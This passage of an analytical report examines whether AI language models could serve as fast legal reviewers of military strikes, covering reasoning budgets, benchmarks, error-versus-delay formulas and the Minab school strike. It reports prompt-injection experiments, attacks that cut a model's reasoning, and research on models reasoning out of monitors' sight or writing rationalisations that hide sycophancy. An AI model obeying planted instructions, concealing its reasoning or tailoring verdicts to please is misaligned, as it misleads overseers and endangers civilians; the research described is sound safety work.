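A model may also fail to request missing information. Li and colleagues removed sentences from their scenarios and scored the quality of the models' tactical decisions on a scale from 0 to 1. The score of Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in the study, fell from 0.84 to 0.74 when 40 per cent of the information was missing, and to 0.52 when 60 per cent was. It fell further, to 0.48, when they replaced 40 per cent of the information with conflicting reports.

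With so much information missing, the models did not consistently become more cautious or ask for clarification. They often based their decisions on whatever information remained, such as the number of troops on each side. These scores measure tactics, not legal review, but a reviewer that worked the same way might treat the road as empty because the case file did not mention any children. A simple rule could hold the review until the file contained a recent observation of the road, but someone would still need time to make that observation.

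## Does longer reasoning make a machine's legal judgment more reliable?

A little reasoning usually improves a language model's answers to legal questions, but letting it reason longer does not keep improving them. In the most informative experiment so far, scores rose most when models reasoned briefly instead of answering at once. With longer reasoning, most scores levelled off and some fell.

That experiment used criminal cases from China. No known public test varies a model's reasoning time on targeting law, so any conclusion about strike review relies on comparison with other kinds of law and with logic puzzles.

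### Setting and measuring a reasoning budget

Users can set a reasoning budget in several ways. Some models offer effort levels, such as low, medium and high. Others accept a token limit, such as 1,024 tokens. With open models, researchers can also force longer reasoning by adding the word "Wait" when the model is about to finish. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) used all of these methods on 14 models.

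To measure the effect, researchers run the same cases at several budgets and plot the average score at each. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) defines the resulting curve as:

G(B) = E[Uₓ(ô_B(x; ξ))]

Here B is the budget, x is a case, and ô_B is the system's answer to that case within the budget. ξ is the randomness in the model's answers, Uₓ is the value of the answer, and E is the average over cases and repetitions. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, G(B) is the model's accuracy at budget B.

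In a strike review, an answer that arrives after the deadline may be worth nothing. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested models that had to decide whether to accept an option or continue. Switching on reasoning reduced the losses from continuing when they should have accepted. Raising the effort from low to medium, and then to high, brought no detectable gain across 1,200 cases, but the share of answers that arrived within ten seconds fell from 99.8 per cent at low effort to 91.1 per cent at high effort.

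Suppose a legal reviewer with a ten-second limit had the same delays, and its verdicts were right 80 per cent of the time at low effort and 82 per cent at high effort. If late verdicts were as accurate as the others, the reviewer would give a correct verdict on time in about 80 per cent of cases at low effort and about 75 per cent at high effort, so high effort would be the worse setting despite its greater accuracy.

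### Tests on legal tasks

In *The Cases LJP Never Sees*, Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a test from 4,630 real decisions by Chinese prosecutors. A model reads the facts and evidence and chooses one of four outcomes: prosecute, drop the case for lack of evidence, drop it because the conduct was not a crime or the law excludes liability, or drop it as a matter of discretion although the suspect is guilty. They ran five models at different reasoning budgets and averaged the results over eight repetitions.

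They scored each outcome by combining how often the model was right when it chose that outcome with the share of that outcome's true cases it found. The table gives the average score over the four outcomes, where 1 is perfect.

| Model | Smallest budget tested | Best budget | Largest budget tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 (none) | 0.64 (high) | 0.41 (extra high) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.78 (low) | 0.81 (medium) | 0.80 (high) |
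| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 (none) | 0.68 (1,024 tokens) | 0.65 (4,096 tokens) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.69 (none) | 0.72 (extra high) | 0.72 (extra high) |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 0.63 (none) | 0.74 (2,048 tokens) | 0.74 (4,096 tokens) |

All four models that the researchers also tested without reasoning did better with some reasoning than with none. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro did best at its largest reasoning budget. GPT-5.4's scores collapsed on every kind of case at its highest setting. This could mean that the model often failed to give a usable verdict, but the scores alone are not enough to confirm this.

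The choice of model affected scores more than reasoning effort did. Gemini 3.1 Pro at low effort scored higher than the other four models at any setting. An army seeking a better reviewer might therefore gain more from changing the model than from waiting longer for its answer.

For the four models with a no-reasoning score, reasoning helped most in cases where the conduct was not criminal or the law excluded liability. GPT-5.4 rose from 0.54 to 0.78 on these cases at medium effort, and Qwen3.6 Max rose from 0.58 to 0.81 with 2,048 tokens. Such cases require a model to identify that a rule which seems to apply does not. A strike reviewer has a similar task when a target looks lawful but falls under an exception.

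Longer reasoning had less consistent effects where prosecutors had used their discretion. GPT-5.4 fell from 0.45 to 0.38 at medium effort. Qwen3.6 Max rose from 0.55 to 0.69 with 512 tokens, then fell to 0.61 with 4,096. Judging proportionality also requires weighing things that have no common measure, so these results are a reason to doubt that longer reasoning would reliably improve that part of a review. The comparison is loose because a prosecutor who shows mercy weighs different things from a commander who expects civilian deaths.

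Reasoning helped much less on the simpler choice between prosecuting and not prosecuting, which is more like a decision to strike or hold. Of the four models with a no-reasoning score, only Qwen3.6 Max clearly improved, and GPT-5.4 did worse at every reasoning budget than with none. Much of the benefit of reasoning therefore came from finding the right ground for dropping a case. That is still useful in a strike cell, because staff can send the drone round again if the evidence is insufficient but have no reason to if the law forbids the strike.

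#### Applying rules in several steps

The best argument for a reasoning budget is that many legal questions take several steps. Zhang, Gray and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter*, tested this with arguments about precedent. A lawyer may argue that an earlier judgment does not apply because the facts of the new case differ. The other side may reply that another fact in the new case serves the same purpose. To judge the reply, a model must trace which facts support which legal point and check whether a stronger opposing fact blocks a weaker one.

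On this task, a version of the model Qwen3 that reasons before answering was right in about 79 per cent of cases, while a version that answers at once was right in 30 per cent. Developers trained the two versions separately, so reasoning time may not explain the whole gap.

When models had to find every important difference between two cases, even the best was right only 34 per cent of the time. Models also wrote more reasoning before wrong answers than before right ones, so an officer should not take a long analysis as a sign of a sound one. The length did not necessarily cause the errors, because hard cases make a model both write more and fail more often.

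Two other legal tests gave mixed results. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) uses Chinese material to test models that compare and grade legal answers. Reasoning usually improved their grading, and the study suggests that it helps models detect unsupported claims and resist fluent but weak arguments. *HireWatch* (2026) tests whether models follow US employment law under workplace pressure, and the effect of reasoning varied between models and kinds of pressure.

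Reasoning can also make a model more consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) gave models tasks that people find simple and counted how many they solved in all four attempts. Gemini 3.6 Flash solved 8.0 per cent with minimal reasoning effort and 44.7 per cent with high effort. Low effort produced 78 per cent of that improvement. A commander needs this consistency from a reviewer, since a verdict that changes when someone resubmits the same file is of little use.

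A consistent verdict should also stay the same when the wording changes but the meaning does not. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on logic questions about what was in front of or behind what, each in two equivalent wordings. Low reasoning effort raised accuracy on the original wording by 20.6 percentage points over no reasoning. On the largest puzzles, the model at high effort was 94 per cent accurate on the original wording but only 65 per cent accurate on the equivalent one, despite averaging more than 15,000 tokens of reasoning.

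#### Missing knowledge

Longer reasoning cannot supply a rule the model has not learned. The 14-model study of reasoning budgets found that it was not yet effective for questions that depend mainly on knowledge. In *LawThinker* (2026), models that reasoned from memory alone scored below 50 per cent overall on simulated legal work, partly because they invented legal provisions. Systems that alternated between reasoning and retrieval did more than 13 per cent better. A strike reviewer may therefore benefit more from a few seconds retrieving the current rules of engagement than from the same time reasoning about rules it recalls imperfectly.

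This matters for targeting because there are few tests of public international law. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have tested proportionality and treaty interpretation far less than private and domestic law. In the paper's trial on the right to water, leading models scored about 50 to 57 per cent, and on questions with fixed answers they did worst at detecting violations. The paper also mentions a proposal for a test based on the Geneva Conventions.

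The legal part of WARBENCH, the military test by Li and colleagues, compared verdicts with and without expert checklists but did not vary reasoning time. Neither did the conflict simulations in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025), in which models chose civilian targets. To test the effect of reasoning time, researchers could give one model the same targeting cases at several reasoning budgets and compare its verdicts with those of military lawyers. They would have to report wrongful approvals and wrongful objections separately, since a larger budget might reduce one and increase the other.

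### Resistance to misleading text

A case file may contain text that pushes the reviewer towards a wrong verdict. An enemy could plant instructions in messages he expects to be intercepted, or an officer who wants the strike could slant the description of the target. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, January 2025) tested whether more reasoning helped two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, resist such manipulation.

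In one experiment, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem while other text was designed to make them answer 42. In another, they looked for a fact on a web page where the researchers had inserted instructions to write "COMPROMISED" instead. As the models reasoned for longer, the attacks succeeded less often, and in many settings the success rate fell almost to zero. The researchers had not trained the models to resist these attacks.

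Forty human testers, who didn't know which of five reasoning levels o1-preview was using, also tried to make it break its content rules. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The averages for the three levels in between were almost the same, at 15.6 to 16.8.

These gains depended on clear rules. When a rule left room for interpretation, attackers rephrased a forbidden request so that answering it no longer clearly broke the rule, and they succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues compare the rules to law and the model to a judge who became more reliable with more time where the law was unambiguous. By this logic, more reasoning time should help a strike reviewer follow "no strikes on listed sites without approval" more than "no excessive civilian harm".

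*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning adds the most protection to models that already resist attacks fairly well. Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found that smaller open models can benefit too, which is relevant to a machine reviewer running on a laptop at a command post. But they found that longer reasoning makes a model easier to attack if the attacker can access its intermediate reasoning. An army would therefore have to hide the reviewer's reasoning from the enemy while letting its own lawyers read it.

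Attackers can also make a model reason less. Zaremba and colleagues found a prompt that did this, especially to o1-mini, and so made the models easier to mislead. The army could detect such an attack by checking for reviews with unusually little reasoning.

### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer. In one set of tests, they asked the models for more or less reasoning. In the other, they let each model choose how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

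The researchers' simplest questions described two items, such as an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits you have. The answer was always two, but the researchers inserted irrelevant probabilities or computer code between the description and the question. Claude Opus 4 was right almost every time without reasoning, but with long reasoning its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent on the questions with probabilities and to about 80 per cent on those with code. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70 per cent on its shortest answers to 30 per cent on its longest.

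Transcripts show that the models first considered the distracting details, then came close to the simple answer, then returned to the details in an attempt to use everything in the prompt. A strike file contains many legally irrelevant facts, such as old incidents in the same district, and a model that reviews the file this way could give weight to them.

In a more realistic task, the models had to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, it gave less weight to study and more to sleep and stress, which were plausible but weak predictors, and its predictions became less accurate. Something similar happened to the people who watched the white Corolla in Kabul for eight hours, though they were receiving new footage, while the model had only the facts it started with.

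Worked examples largely prevented the mistake. When the prompt included other students with their actual grades, the models kept relying on study hours. Past cases with sound verdicts might help a strike reviewer in the same way, though nobody has tested this with different reasoning budgets.

The decline did not appear in every model or task. The accuracy of OpenAI's o3 stayed steady on the questions with irrelevant probabilities and improved with a larger requested budget on those with code. Longer reasoning did not harm accuracy on standard arithmetic tests. Gema and colleagues were looking for tasks that caused trouble, and the models they tested are more than a year old.

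Newer models still show the problem on some tasks. *CaveBench* (2026) asked 200 six-step questions about images of physical apparatus. Going from low to high effort raised the score of OpenAI's Sol from 59.5 to 74.0 per cent but lowered Gemini's from 15.5 to 8.0 per cent. Even Sol did worse on questions about some apparatus. The study suggests that more effort can lead a model to examine more details of an image and carry any misreading into its later steps.

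Reviewers must sometimes also judge intent, such as whether armed men are preparing to attack. In *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026), more reasoning effort made no significant difference on two tests of understanding other people's beliefs and intentions.

A commander may want to know how confident the reviewer is in its conclusion. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) finds that too much reasoning makes a model's stated confidence a poorer guide to whether it is right. If a reviewer reports 90 per cent confidence but is right only 70 per cent of the time, a rule that holds strikes when reported confidence is below 80 per cent would let many of its mistakes through.

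### One strike at three budgets

Suppose a reviewer receives the file on the lorry at the garage. The file describes objects that look like rockets and a clinic eighty metres away, and it includes a photograph of an empty road. As background, it also mentions that the armed group fired rockets from the same street last year.

The rules of engagement run to forty pages. Paragraph 6 allows strikes on vehicles carrying rockets. Paragraph 31 requires a higher commander to approve any strike within 100 metres of a site on the no-strike list, and paragraph 33 removes that requirement if the enemy is about to fire. The photograph was taken in the morning, when the children were at school. They are now in the road, but the file does not give the time the photograph was taken.

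Without reasoning, the model writes a 300-token answer in three seconds, at 100 tokens a second. It matches the lorry to paragraph 6 and classes the strike as allowed under the rules. It misses the exception, although the file and the rules contain everything needed to find it.

With 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the model completes its answer after 13 seconds, and the extra ten seconds allow it to correct the mistake. It looks for limits on paragraph 6, finds paragraph 31, and compares 80 metres with 100. It then checks paragraph 33, finds no sign that the group is about to fire, and objects until the higher commander approves.

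With 6,000 tokens of reasoning, the model completes its answer in 63 seconds. With more room to reason, it might notice that the photograph has no timestamp and ask for a new one. It might also return to last year's rocket attack, treat it as a sign that another is about to begin, apply paragraph 33 and withdraw a correct objection.

The model cannot detect the children in the road from the photograph at any of these reasoning budgets. At best, it can flag the photograph as inconclusive and request a new one. A request at 13 seconds would start the drone's second look 50 seconds sooner than a request at 63 seconds.

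More reasoning would probably also do little to help a model tell rockets from pipes in a poor image. In *Humanity's First Exam*, raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score from 55.1 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 per cent on visual tasks.

### Written reasoning as a record

Written reasoning also gives people something to check. In the second version of the review, a lawyer could see that the model had found paragraph 31 and measured the distance to the clinic. In the third, the lawyer could find the step where the model treated last year's attack as evidence of a new one. Investigators could look for the same step after a bad strike, which would help because hurried strikes often leave little documentation.

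OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measured how much a model's written reasoning reveals about its behavior. In 13 evaluations, a second program, the monitor, was used to infer how a model had behaved, such as whether it had cheated or relied on a hint. Monitors given the reasoning did much better in almost every setting than monitors given only actions and answers, and longer reasoning made the behavior easier to infer. Limiting how long a model reasons can therefore make its legal review harder to check, even when the verdict is no worse.

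A model may settle on an answer first and then write reasons that justify it. OpenAI's models did very poorly on Scruples, a test of whether their reasoning reveals sycophancy (changing their behaviour to please or agree with the user). They did much better on most of the other evaluations.

This weakness is serious for strike review because officers often signal the answer they want. If an officer writes "confirm that this strike is lawful", the model might comply and produce a legal argument that never mentions the officer's preference. Longer reasoning would then only make the argument look more thorough. One way to test for this is to submit the same facts with a neutral question and see whether the verdict changes.

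#### Hard problems without visible steps

Until recently, people could assume that a model needed to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, but that assumption weakened in late 2026. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that several properties that help people monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected.

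In one test, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing out any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A separate analysis, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gives a similar figure. It estimates that, without written reasoning, the model succeeds half the time on tasks that would probably take a human 15 to 40 minutes, but it describes its estimates as rough.

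In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better base models, meaning models before the later stages of training, reason better without visible steps. They expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

Most of the experiments on reasoning budgets used earlier models, so they may overstate how much reliability a current model loses by answering at once. A model like Astra might find paragraph 31 in three seconds. But the evidence comes mainly from mathematics, and nobody has published a similar measurement for law.

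The quick answer would give the officer less reasoning to check. An objection that cites paragraph 31 is still easy to verify, because the officer can read the paragraph and measure the distance. An approval is harder to verify, because the officer needs to know which exceptions the model considered and why it rejected them.

Two methods can recover some of the record. OpenAI found that a smaller model that reasons longer can nearly match the capability of a larger model that reasons less, and is easier to monitor. It calls the lost capability a "monitorability tax". The comparison doesn't account for how long people wait for an answer, which matters a lot in a ten-minute strike. OpenAI also found that asking models follow-up questions about their answers made them easier to monitor, especially if they had reasoned little at first. Most of the useful information was in the new reasoning rather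 than the replies.

Even when a model writes out its reasoning, the customer may not see all of it. The Stack quotes Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, as saying the institute found Astra's raw reasoning "more compressed and sometimes harder to interpret". During the institute's tests, OpenAI's service for users did not always supply summaries of the reasoning, and up to 80 per cent were missing on long simulated cyber tasks. An army that wanted its lawyers to check a machine reviewer's reasoning would need access to the full text before it relied on the system.

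## Can a fast check be made reliable enough to use?

A check that finishes within seconds can probably be reliable enough for strikes whose legal questions lawyers have mostly settled in advance. For other strikes, it can at least pick out the cases that need a longer review. But the target may leave during that review, so the designers of a machine reviewer have to decide how long a strike should wait.

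### When waiting pays

A simple formula adds up the two costs of a review that lasts t seconds:

L(t) = H·e(t) + M·(1 − exp(−t/τ))

L(t) is the average loss after t seconds of review. H is the harm of a wrongful strike, and e(t) is the chance that one goes ahead after that review. M is the loss when a lawful target gets away, and the expression in brackets is the chance that the target has gone after t seconds. τ is the typical time, in seconds, that such a target stays available, and 63 per cent of such targets have gone after τ seconds.

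The numbers below are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for strike reviews. Suppose the error rate is e(t) = 0.02 + 0.08·exp(−t/30), so an immediate answer is wrong 10 per cent of the time. The rate falls quickly at first and levels off at 2 per cent, much as scores levelled off in most tests of longer reasoning. Suppose also that a wrongful strike does ten times as much harm as losing a lawful target, so H = 10M. The table gives the average loss in multiples of M.

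| Length of review | Error rate | Loss, ten-minute window | Loss, one-minute window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | 10% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 28 seconds | 5.1% | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| 88 seconds | 2.4% | 0.38 | 1.01 |
| 300 seconds | 2.0% | 0.59 | 1.19 |

The best review ends when one more second would prevent exactly as much harm as it would cost in lost targets:

(0.08·H/30)·exp(−t/30) = (M/τ)·exp(−t/τ)

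Solving this for t gives about 88 seconds when τ is 600 seconds and 28 seconds when τ is 60 seconds. With the one-minute window, an 88-second review does slightly worse than an immediate answer, because 77 per cent of the targets have gone by the time it ends. If the typical window is shorter than 37.5 seconds, the formula gives a best review time of zero.

The formula is slightly biased against waiting because it counts the harm of a wrongful strike even when the target has gone and nobody fires. Correcting this raises the best review times to 91 and 33 seconds.

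Staff already estimate something like τ. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell them to work out a target's "window of vulnerability" in the fix step and to update it while they track the target. For time-sensitive targets, commanders must also weigh the risk to civilians against the danger of not striking. Since doctrine forbids basing a strike decision on numbers alone, the formula is better suited to setting how long a review lasts than to approving a strike.

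It also assumes that more time reduces the error rate, which is untrue if the reviewer lacks a crucial fact. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the objects on the lorry at the garage are pipes, and reasoning cannot change that. The average loss from striking would then be 2M, twice the loss from letting the lorry go. If the lorry's typical window is ten minutes, waiting three minutes for the drone to take a second look gives it a 26 per cent chance of getting away, an average loss of at most 0.26M. The second look is well worth that risk, but three more minutes of reasoning would not be, because the reviewer would still not know what the objects were.

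### The legal objection

Under the formula, a large enough military gain can outweigh doubt about a target. If delay endangers troops, M might be as large as H. Firing without any review would then score best whenever the typical window was shorter than about six minutes. A strike would score higher than holding fire even when the target was as likely to be civilian as not.

The law does not allow this trade. Military disadvantage can excuse omitting a precaution, but not attacking without adequate grounds for believing the target is lawful. Wolf compares the duty to verify with the ban on deliberately attacking civilian objects, which no state could argue is too burdensome to obey. A commander who skips verification to save time may also face criminal charges. According to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*, gross failures to verify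 a target can be evidence of the intent, knowledge or recklessness needed to prove a war crime.

The error rate e(t) is an average over many strikes, but the law requires a judgement about each one. A reviewer with a 2 per cent error rate might have excellent evidence for 98 of 100 targets and none for the other two, and its good average would not justify striking those two.

Still, some trade between speed and certainty must be lawful, because the law does not demand certainty and the precautions it requires depend partly on the time available. The formula could therefore suggest how much further review is worthwhile, but every strike, however urgent, would first need specific facts that identify the target and a recent look at its surroundings.

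An upper limit on the error rate would have a similar effect. With a limit of 4 per cent, the review in the one-minute case would have to last 42 seconds instead of 28, and half of targets would escape instead of 37 per cent. No treaty or manual sets an error limit, so a government that wanted one would have to choose and defend a figure.

### Legal work done in advance

Preparation, like waiting, could reduce errors. If it cut the error rate of an immediate answer from 10 to 6 per cent, the loss in the one-minute case would fall to 0.60M, compared with 0.89M for the best review without that preparation.

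The Joint Chiefs' doctrine similarly calls for "as much coordination and decision making as possible in advance" for time-sensitive targets. No-strike lists are one example of such advance decisions, and a program can check them almost instantly.

Lawyers can also approve whole classes of target. They might decide that all active members of an armed group are lawful targets unless they are wounded or have surrendered. Under US practice, commanders can declare certain groups hostile, and troops may then attack any member they have positively identified. The check in the last few seconds then only has to establish whether this person or object belongs to the class.

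It can still be difficult to tell whether a target belongs to an approved class. Wolf points out that people usually recognise members of a class by signs that merely accompany what makes them lawful targets. Soldiers are lawful targets because they belong to an enemy army. Their uniform is only a sign of this, though a very reliable one in a war between regular armies that enforce uniforms. Long cylinders on a lorry are a much weaker sign of rockets. An approval of "vehicles carrying rockets" therefore helps a fast check only if it also specifies what evidence is enough.

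Commanders can also set some guidance in advance, including how much risk they will accept. The Joint Chiefs give the example of enemy weapons of mass destruction in a major war, where a commander may accept more danger to civilians in order to strike sooner. In a limited operation, the same commander may require slower and more detailed coordination. A program can apply such instructions quickly, but nobody can fully settle proportionality in advance, because it depends on who is near the target at the time of the strike.

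#### Stored judgements go stale

Anything decided in advance can become outdated. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, an American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. In *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore cite Iranian state media reports that at least 168 children and 14 teachers died. Their sources said the military's preliminary findings pointed to outdated information about a neighbouring naval base.

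The school building had once been part of that base. *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026), a summary of CNN's later reporting for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes satellite images from 2013 that show the school and the base on the same grounds. By 2016 a fence separated them, and the school had its own entrance. Images from December 2025 show people playing in the schoolyard.

According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst flagged the changes in 2019 in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Staff reviewed the building several times after it became a school, but nobody updated its entry.

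Two target databases displayed warnings that staff had to update the entries on Iranian targets before using them. According to 袁's summary, senior commanders bypassed the warnings for expediency. Pentagon leaders were pressing for targets, and analysts had time to update only the most important ones, such as missile launchers and aircraft that directly threatened US forces. Some of the other entries relied on ten-year-old intelligence. CNN's sources said that bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike, and The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) also recounts this claim.

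According to unnamed officials cited in Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026), the Pentagon planned in October 2026 to withhold its own report until after the November midterm elections.

A machine legal reviewer that relied on the database entry would have approved the strike, no matter how long it reasoned. A much simpler program could have caught the problem by comparing the age of the latest image with a set maximum. The databases already displayed such warnings, so the more important question is what power a warning should have.

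#### Keeping the inputs current

The US *Law of War Manual* lists precautions against outdated judgements, including reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals, and whenever new information arrives, to see whether the enemy still uses them for military purposes. Ezekannagha's recommendations for targeting software, such as regular database checks and a named person to keep the data current, serve the same purpose. She adds in her Lieber Institute article that someone at each level of command should have this job, so that responsibility does not shift between staff sections or pass to a contractor. She also wants operators to learn to recognise and report wrong or incomplete inputs, and units to repeat this training regularly, including exercises with communication problems and difficult judgements about civilians.

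Scheduled checks alone might not have prevented the Minab strike, because staff had looked at the building several times. A named person with access to the 2019 note and the authority to change the entry would have had a better chance of preventing it. Ezekannagha warns that poor maintenance can lead a whole force to break the law even if each commander acts in good faith.

All of this takes people. About 200 people worked on a Pentagon programme, begun in 2022, that called for real-time mapping of where civilians were before an attack, according to ProPublica. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth later cut US Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one, Air Force Times reports. If a force relies on fast checks but employs fewer people to maintain the data, the checks will gradually become less reliable but no slower.

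### A quick screen and a longer review

A two-second screen could check every strike and send only the doubtful ones to a 60-second review. If it sends 15 per cent of strikes for review, the average time is 2 + 0.15 × 60 = 11 seconds per strike.

Suppose the screen misses 20 per cent of unlawful strikes, and the longer review misses 10 per cent of those the screen flags. The share of unlawful strikes that pass is then 0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10 = 0.28, or 28 per cent. A perfect longer review would reduce this only to 20 per cent, because the strikes the screen misses never reach it.

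A stricter screen might miss only 2 per cent but send on half of all cases. The average time would rise to 32 seconds, and about 12 per cent of unlawful strikes would pass. These numbers are also illustrative. For 1,000 proposed strikes, of which 50 are unlawful, the two designs compare as follows:

| | Looser screen | Stricter screen |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes sent to the longer review | 150 | 500 |
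| Average time | 11 seconds | 32 seconds |
| Unlawful strikes that pass | 14 | 6 |
| Lawful strikes sent to the longer review | 110 | 451 |

Giving every strike the 60-second review would let five unlawful strikes through, so the stricter screen protects civilians almost as well in about half the average time. But the stricter screen would also lead to more mistaken objections to lawful strikes. In the WARBENCH test, models without expert checklists judged a fifth of lawful decisions unlawful. At that rate, the longer review would wrongly object to 22 lawful strikes with the looser screen and 90 with the stricter one.

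Difficult cases also take longer than the average. Reviewing a strike that goes to both stages takes 62 seconds, whichever screen the army uses. With a typical window of one minute, 64 per cent of those targets would be gone before the review ended.

#### Choosing which cases to send on

Sending on only the cases in which the screen reports low confidence is risky, because the screen may be overconfident. According to Air Force Times, an earlier Air Force targeting system was right only about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions but reported 90 per cent confidence. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior Air Force intelligence officer, called it "confidently wrong" and attributed the problem to training on the wrong data. A screen that was equally overconfident would clear most of its mistakes instead of sending them on.

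It is safer to choose which strikes to send on using facts that the system can check. The screen could send on any strike near a listed site, any strike without a recent image of the surroundings, and any target outside an approved class. The lorry would meet the first two criteria, because the clinic is eighty metres away and the photograph of the road has no timestamp. The screen could find both problems within its two seconds.

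The analysts who prepared the Iranian targets had to choose which entries to update first, and they chose threats to US forces. That order makes military sense but doesn't take into account where civilians are. A legal screen would need to rank entries by possible civilian harm and by the age of the information.

Strict criteria are easier to justify when there is a second stage of review. Wolf describes a system in which a person who shows every sign of belonging to an armed group has a 99 per cent probability of being a member, but only half of the members show every sign. If the army attacks only people who show every sign, it misses half of its targets. Loosening the criteria finds more members but also misclassifies more civilians. With a two-stage review, the screen could approve attacks only on people who show every sign and send the other cases to the longer review. Those cases would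 take more time, but the army would not have to give up half of its targets.

#### When both stages share a mistake

The calculation assumes that the longer review can detect 90 per cent of the unlawful strikes it receives. But if both stages use a file that wrongly lists pipes as rockets, neither is likely to flag the strike. If half of all unlawful strikes result from false information that neither stage can detect, the looser design would let 64 per cent of unlawful strikes through, and the stricter one 56 per cent.

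The second stage therefore needs information that the first did not have. Wolf similarly distinguishes people who reassess the data a system has already used from people who apply a further test of their own. At the garage, the longer review could request a new image of the road or ask the analyst what the objects looked like.

An army would also have to test the screen before relying on it. If the screen caught all of 150 unlawful test strikes, the army could be 95 per cent confident that it would miss no more than about 2 per cent of similar ones. The legal part of WARBENCH had only about 14 unlawful decisions, and a screen that caught all of them could still miss 19 per cent of similar ones.

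Once the screen was in use, the army could run the longer review on a random sample of the strikes the screen had cleared, doing so afterwards, when nobody was waiting for the answer. This would reveal some of the mistakes the screen missed, though again only those the longer review could detect.

### When the clock runs out

Some reviews will still be unfinished at the deadline for the strike. The designers have to decide in advance whether the system will then hold the strike, let it proceed with a warning, or pass the decision to a person.

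#### Holding the strike

Holding is the safest choice for civilians near the target, but what the attacker loses by it depends on the situation. At the garage, the drone may be able to follow the lorry, so the commander might lose only the chance to strike it there. A unit under artillery fire has much more to lose. If its radar has traced the shells to a gun beside a farmhouse, a hold would keep the unit from firing back while more shells arrived, and soldiers could die because a lawful shot came too late.

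An enemy could also exploit the rule. If the reviewer runs in a distant data centre, jamming the link would prevent reviews from finishing and so stop the unit from firing. An automatic hold would also defeat the purpose of a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile.

Someone therefore has to be able to lift a hold. Ezekannagha argues that if operators cannot change or override a software-generated fire command, the software is in effect making the legal decision. The same reasoning applies to a hold. The system could require an officer who lifts one to give a reason, and store that reason for investigators.

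#### Proceeding with a warning

A warning adds almost no risk for troops under fire, but it protects civilians only if someone acts on it. At Minab, commanders reportedly had warnings and bypassed them. A hold would probably have done little military harm there. If analysts gave the target too low a priority to update it before the war, commanders could hardly have needed to strike it on the first day.

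An expired deadline does not make a strike lawful, so the commander needs adequate grounds that do not depend on the unfinished review. A useful warning would name what is missing, such as "nobody has confirmed that the objects are rockets". If a general message that the review is incomplete appeared on many strikes, people would probably soon stop reading it.

#### Passing the decision to a person

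The third option works only if the officer has time to decide. If a strike must happen within 60 seconds and the officer needs 20 seconds to understand the case, the machine has to hand it over within the first 40. If the case arrives with three seconds left, the officer can only guess.

Wolf describes a "human plausibility test", in which a person looks at a proposed target and some of the data and judges whether the target seems right. The test's value would probably depend on the time available, the person's training and working hours, and how easy the system is to understand.

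US Army leaders are preparing for 1,500 targets a day. At that volume, spending four minutes on each case that the screen sent on would take 15 hours of work a day with the looser screen and 50 with the stricter one. On twelve-hour shifts, the looser screen would require two people and the stricter one five, with more needed if cases arrived in bursts.

#### Different defaults for different strikes

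A single default for every strike would be a poor choice, because delay does much more harm in some situations than in others. For planned strikes and for targets that staff can keep watching, the system could hold the strike until a named officer decides. For troops under fire, it could let the strike proceed with a warning if the screen has found no protected site or civilians nearby. The system would hold an order to shoot prisoners in any situation, because such an order is manifestly unlawful.

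The exception for troops under fire would create an incentive to claim self-defence, as troops reportedly did during the campaign against the Islamic State group. The system could require some evidence of an attack, such as the radar trace of incoming shells. But some troops under attack would have no such evidence, so an officer would still need the power to lift the hold for them.

### Checking again until the weapon is released

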